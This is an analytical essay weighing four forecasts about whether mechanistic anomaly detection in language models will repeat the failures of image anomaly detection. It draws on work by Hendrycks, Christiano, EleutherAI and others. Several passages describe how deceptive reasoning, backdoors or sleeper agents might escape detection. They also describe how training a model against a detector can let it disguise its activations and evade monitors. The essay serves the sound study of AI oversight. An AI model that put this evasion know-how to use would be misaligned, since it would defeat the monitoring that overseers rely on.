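In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside reviewed anomaly detection in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They describe detecting image anomalies as one of the hardest problems in image understanding. They say progress had been even slower than in adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attacks), possibly because fewer people worked on it. They also write that if classifiers reached 100% accuracy, anomaly detection would still be far from solved in simple settings where no one is trying to fool the model.

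Their overall assessment is more favourable than these remarks suggest. They call anomaly detection indispensable, and they give both it and backdoor research their top rating for importance and a middle rating for tractability. But they give their lowest tractability rating to transparency research, which tries to make models' workings understandable, because researchers had struggled to find a solid approach. MAD draws on all three areas, so none of these ratings applies to it directly, and the ratings predate the tests on quirky models and functional attribution.

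### A modest addition to trained monitors

Feng and colleagues explicitly make a version of the second forecast. They argue that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring language models because a guard model checks whether a conversation looks safe, while a novelty detector checks whether it resembles the training data. A conversation that fails either test deserves attention. "Modest" describes the small gain they measured and is not their own word.

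The strongest argument for this forecast is that the novelty detector only has to catch some cases that the guard model misses. Hendrycks and Woodside make a related argument for defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that some catch what others miss. Organisations that run hazardous systems already use detection as one of these safeguards.

A weak detector is much more useful against failures that recur. Johnston and colleagues think mechanistic anomaly detection may be effective in low-stakes settings, where developers can collect anomalies as they arise and improve the detector. They think high-stakes settings, where developers must catch the first anomaly, probably need better detectors and better evaluations.

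The guard model alone caught 2.8% of secret tool use cases, and adding the Mahalanobis score raised this to 8.5%. If such a failure happened 25 times and each case had an independent chance of detection, the guard model would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.972²⁵, or about 51%. Adding the Mahalanobis score would raise this to 1 − 0.915²⁵, or about 89%. Both probabilities may be too high, because a monitor that misses one case may miss similar cases for the same reason. And if the first case did irreversible harm, the monitor would miss it more than 90% of the time even with the Mahalanobis score.

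Hendrycks and Woodside list a harsher version of this objection, without necessarily endorsing it: a detector that flags a rogue model only once the model is virtually unstoppable is too late. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding to warnings because so many are false.

This forecast is the best supported of the four, but its main evidence is about monitors that read text, and their success would not show that MAD works.

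### Looking at computation gives better results

The third forecast is that detectors of unfamiliar computation should succeed where image detectors failed. It assumes that image detectors failed mainly because a classifier's features lacked the information the detectors needed, and that abnormal behaviour in a language model has its own mechanism, which a detector can find.

Paul Christiano supports part of this forecast in his 2022 post for ARC, writing that ARC is tentatively optimistic about MAD if ARC can find explanations for a model's key behaviours. He thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason will be that ARC can't define or find these explanations. He does not claim that MAD removes the main cause of the image failures, so that comparison is an inference from his proposal.

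A good argument for the inference is that a difference in behaviour must also appear in the model's activations. Functional attribution provides some experimental support, since it detected backdoors much better than it detected unfamiliar pictures.

Several readers of the 2022 post were sceptical. One of them, Charlie Steiner, suspected that the plan needed a second AI to judge the first one's reasoning, and then a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that the detector only has to search for an explanation of the trusted behaviour, and then for a part of that explanation that leaves the new case unexplained. A computer can check the result of each search, so developers wouldn't have to trust another AI's judgement.

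Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might influence a model's answers throughout training, which would make it part of the normal explanation. Christiano proposed removing the part of the explanation that never varied. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and always chooses the truth in training. A reduced explanation can replace this choice with the fixed decision "tell the truth" and still account for everything in the trusted set. If the model later lies, the reduced explanation no longer accounts for its answer, and the detector flags it.

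Ramana Kumar objected that the approach was unfalsifiable because it seemed to him to define what a model knows by the explanations that account for its outputs, which would rule out counterexamples from the start. Christiano replied that each step of the plan could fail and that researchers could test a finished method on backdoors or tampered sensors. He added that success on such tests would not prove that the method works on real tampering. ARC still has no finished method, so nobody can run these tests on its version of MAD.

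Interest in this version has since declined. In 2022 ARC said that about a third of its research was on using explanations to detect anomalies. By 2026 ARC treated mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as optional, and EleutherAI had made it a low priority. These decisions make rapid progress less likely, but they are weaker evidence against ARC's method than a failed test would be.

### The image record predicts little

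The fourth and most cautious forecast is that perhaps neither the failures nor the successes carry over, because the target, the opponent and the available labels all differ between the two tasks.

None of the researchers discussed here states this forecast about MAD, but some make related arguments. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues point out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to software, and say we should expect software safety methods not to generalise to machine learning. Hendrycks and Woodside report that research on adversarial attacks has been criticised because little knowledge seems to transfer between vision and text.

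Erik Jenner and his collaborators take a middle position in their 2024 list of MAD projects. They think research on OOD detection, backdoors and adversarial examples can contribute methods and baselines, and they expect incremental progress with standard machine-learning techniques. But they caution that backdoor and adversarial-example detection assume specific threats that differ from the ones motivating MAD. They are unsure how much this difference matters in practice.

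Johnston and colleagues found two results that didn't carry over to quirky models. Relative Mahalanobis clearly beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in one image comparison with ResNet-50, but a simplified version did worse than the plain distance on quirky models. They also tried a probe that separates true statements from common misconceptions, inspired by a detector of "sleeper agents", language models with a planted harmful behaviour. The probe worked much less well on quirky models than the detector did on sleeper agents, with an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral. If results don't always transfer between two kinds of altered language model, there is even less reason to trust that results from images will.

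This argument widens the range of plausible outcomes without making success more likely. It also can't apply to every result in the image record. Hundreds of irrelevant directions can hide one useful direction in a language model's activations for the same mathematical reason as in an image classifier's.

### How to use an imperfect precedent

To decide what carries over, we can identify the cause of each past result, ask whether that cause is present in the new case, and use only the results that pass this test. If C means that the cause is present and F means that the new method fails, then

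P(F) = P(C) P(F | C) + (1 − P(C)) P(F | not C).

Suppose a method fails 80% of the time when a certain cause is present and 40% of the time when it is absent. If there is a 25% chance that the cause is present in the new case, the chance of failure is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. Copying the old failure rate of 80% would be too pessimistic, but the chance of failure would still be 40% even if the cause were certain to be absent.

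Someone who expects the failures to repeat thinks P(C) is high. Someone who expects better results must think that P(C) and P(F | not C) are both low, and the image record provides little evidence that the second is low. Someone who considers the precedent weak is unsure about both probabilities.

### The wrong objective

Image detectors had the wrong objective in three ways. A classifier's features could lack the information needed to recognize an unfamiliar image, its low confidence could reflect doubt about the label rather than unfamiliarity, and the detector had no description of which differences mattered.

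MAD mostly avoids the first problem when the model's behaviour changes, and a detector that doesn't use the model's confidence avoids the second. Neither solves the lack of a description. The image record therefore gives reason to expect that detectors will struggle to pick out the necessary information, but not to expect that the information will be missing.

A more accurate model of normal data may not solve this remaining problem. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan argues that using likelihoods to find anomalies depends on strong, unstated assumptions, and that poor estimates and the large number of dimensions don't fully explain the difficulty. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found for images.

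Johnston and colleagues tried something similar on Llama's activations with a normalising flow. Scoring prompts by the flow's probability density gave an average AUROC of 0.581, compared with 0.741 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from the flow's output raised the AUROC to 0.737, so the flow had preserved most of the useful information, and the low AUROC came mainly from using density as the anomaly score. But they had trained the flow on the original Llama model, and a flow trained on the fine-tuned model might have done better.

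### Dependence on the kind of anomaly

Detectors that did well on one kind of out-of-distribution image often did badly on another. Each detector is sensitive to certain differences, and without labelled anomalies nobody knows which differences will matter. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has the same problem, so a MAD detector that does well on one kind of anomaly should often do badly on another.

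The tests on language models support the forecast that any detector will have blind spots. None of EleutherAI's detectors worked on every quirky task, and perplexity and the Mahalanobis score helped with different failures in MOOD. But the reversal with relative Mahalanobis suggests that the rankings of particular detectors don't carry over from images, so developers can't use image benchmarks to predict where the blind spots will be.

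Functional attribution is a possible exception. It scored high on every language-model backdoor that Keenan and colleagues tested, and on one quirky arithmetic model. If it did equally well on anomalies nobody had planted, that would be strong evidence that the right measure of computation depends less on the kind of anomaly. The tests so far cover too few kinds of anomaly to show this.

### Improvement with scale

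Larger image models trained on more varied pictures were better at detecting unfamiliar ones, probably because they had learned features that smaller models lacked. The benefit was smaller for subtle anomalies. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that their strongest ImageNet classifier accepted about 63% fewer unfamiliar pictures than their weakest on 14 test sets, but only about 19% fewer on their own, harder set.

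The same cause should help monitors that read text, because a larger guard model can represent more of the distinctions in a conversation. Feng and colleagues tested three sizes in each of two model families, found consistent improvement, and predict the trend will probably continue in larger models. Their data support this prediction for average recall, but recall on some kinds of failure was so low that it could rise for a long time and still be poor.

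It is less clear that scale helps MAD. Enlarging a guard model improves the monitor, but a larger monitored model also changes what the monitor has to detect. That model may separate normal and abnormal reasons for its outputs more clearly, but it may also have more harmless skills that look new and more ways to reach the same answer. Missing information was not the main obstacle, so more information may not help much.

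The experiments on model capability conflict and don't settle whether detection will keep working as models become more capable. Christiano saw no particular reason why ARC's methods would break down when models reach human level. But his hope was for methods based on explanations, and it doesn't extend to detectors that measure overall differences in activations.

Hendrycks and Woodside also doubt that anomalies will be easy to detect once models are more intelligent. They argue that even a superintelligence would probably not catch every rare event the moment it begins, or every attacker with a new strategy.

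### What each forecast predicts

The table lists each forecast's main predictions and compares them with the evidence. These predictions are inferences from the forecasts' premises, except the one about larger monitors, which Feng and colleagues made.

| Forecast | Subtle anomalies | Unseen kinds of anomaly | Larger models | Models trained against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failures repeat | Detectors miss most of them. Favoured for activation-based detectors, but functional attribution's score on the contextual backdoor counts against it. | Every detector has large blind spots. Favoured. | Detection of subtle anomalies improves only slowly. Favoured on images, unclear for MAD. | Detectors fail. Favoured for activation-based detectors, untested for functional attribution. |
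| A modest addition | Monitors catch a few more than a guard model alone. Favoured for text monitors. | Average recall rises, but unevenly. Favoured. | Guard models and combined monitors both improve. Favoured up to 32 billion weights. | Much of the gain disappears. Untested. |
| Better results | Detectors catch them even when the input and output look ordinary. Little direct evidence, because the backdoors had a recognisable reply. | One method works on most kinds. Results for activation-based detectors count against it, and functional attribution has passed only a few tests. | Detection doesn't get worse. Llama's results count weakly against it. | The abnormal mechanism remains detectable. One encouraging result, from a model trained to disguise its activations. |
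| A weak precedent | Image results give little guidance. Untested as a general claim. | Rankings of detectors change between tasks. Favoured by the result for relative Mahalanobis. | The trend may differ from the one on images. Unclear. | Image results give little guidance. Evasion of activation-based detectors counts against it. |

The last column has the fewest relevant tests. Attackers evaded detectors of adversarial images by searching for an image that lacked the property the detector measured. Training a language model against a detector allows a similar search over the model's weights, so detectors of activations should also be possible to evade.

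It is harder to say whether the same will happen to functional attribution, because its test on a model with disguised activations was closer to a fixed attack than to an adaptive one. Jenner and his collaborators leave open whether training against a MAD detector would produce good behaviour or just evasion, and expect the answer to depend on the detector and how the training is done.

One experiment could help considerably in deciding between the forecasts. Researchers could test a detector on a mechanism that no one planted, matching the wording of normal and abnormal cases and fixing the detector before seeing any anomalies. They could repeat the test on models of several sizes, with and without training the models against the detector. High scores throughout would favour the forecast of better results, while good scores only on the easiest version would favour the forecast of repeated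 failure. If the detector missed most cases but caught some that a guard model had missed, it would be a modest addition.
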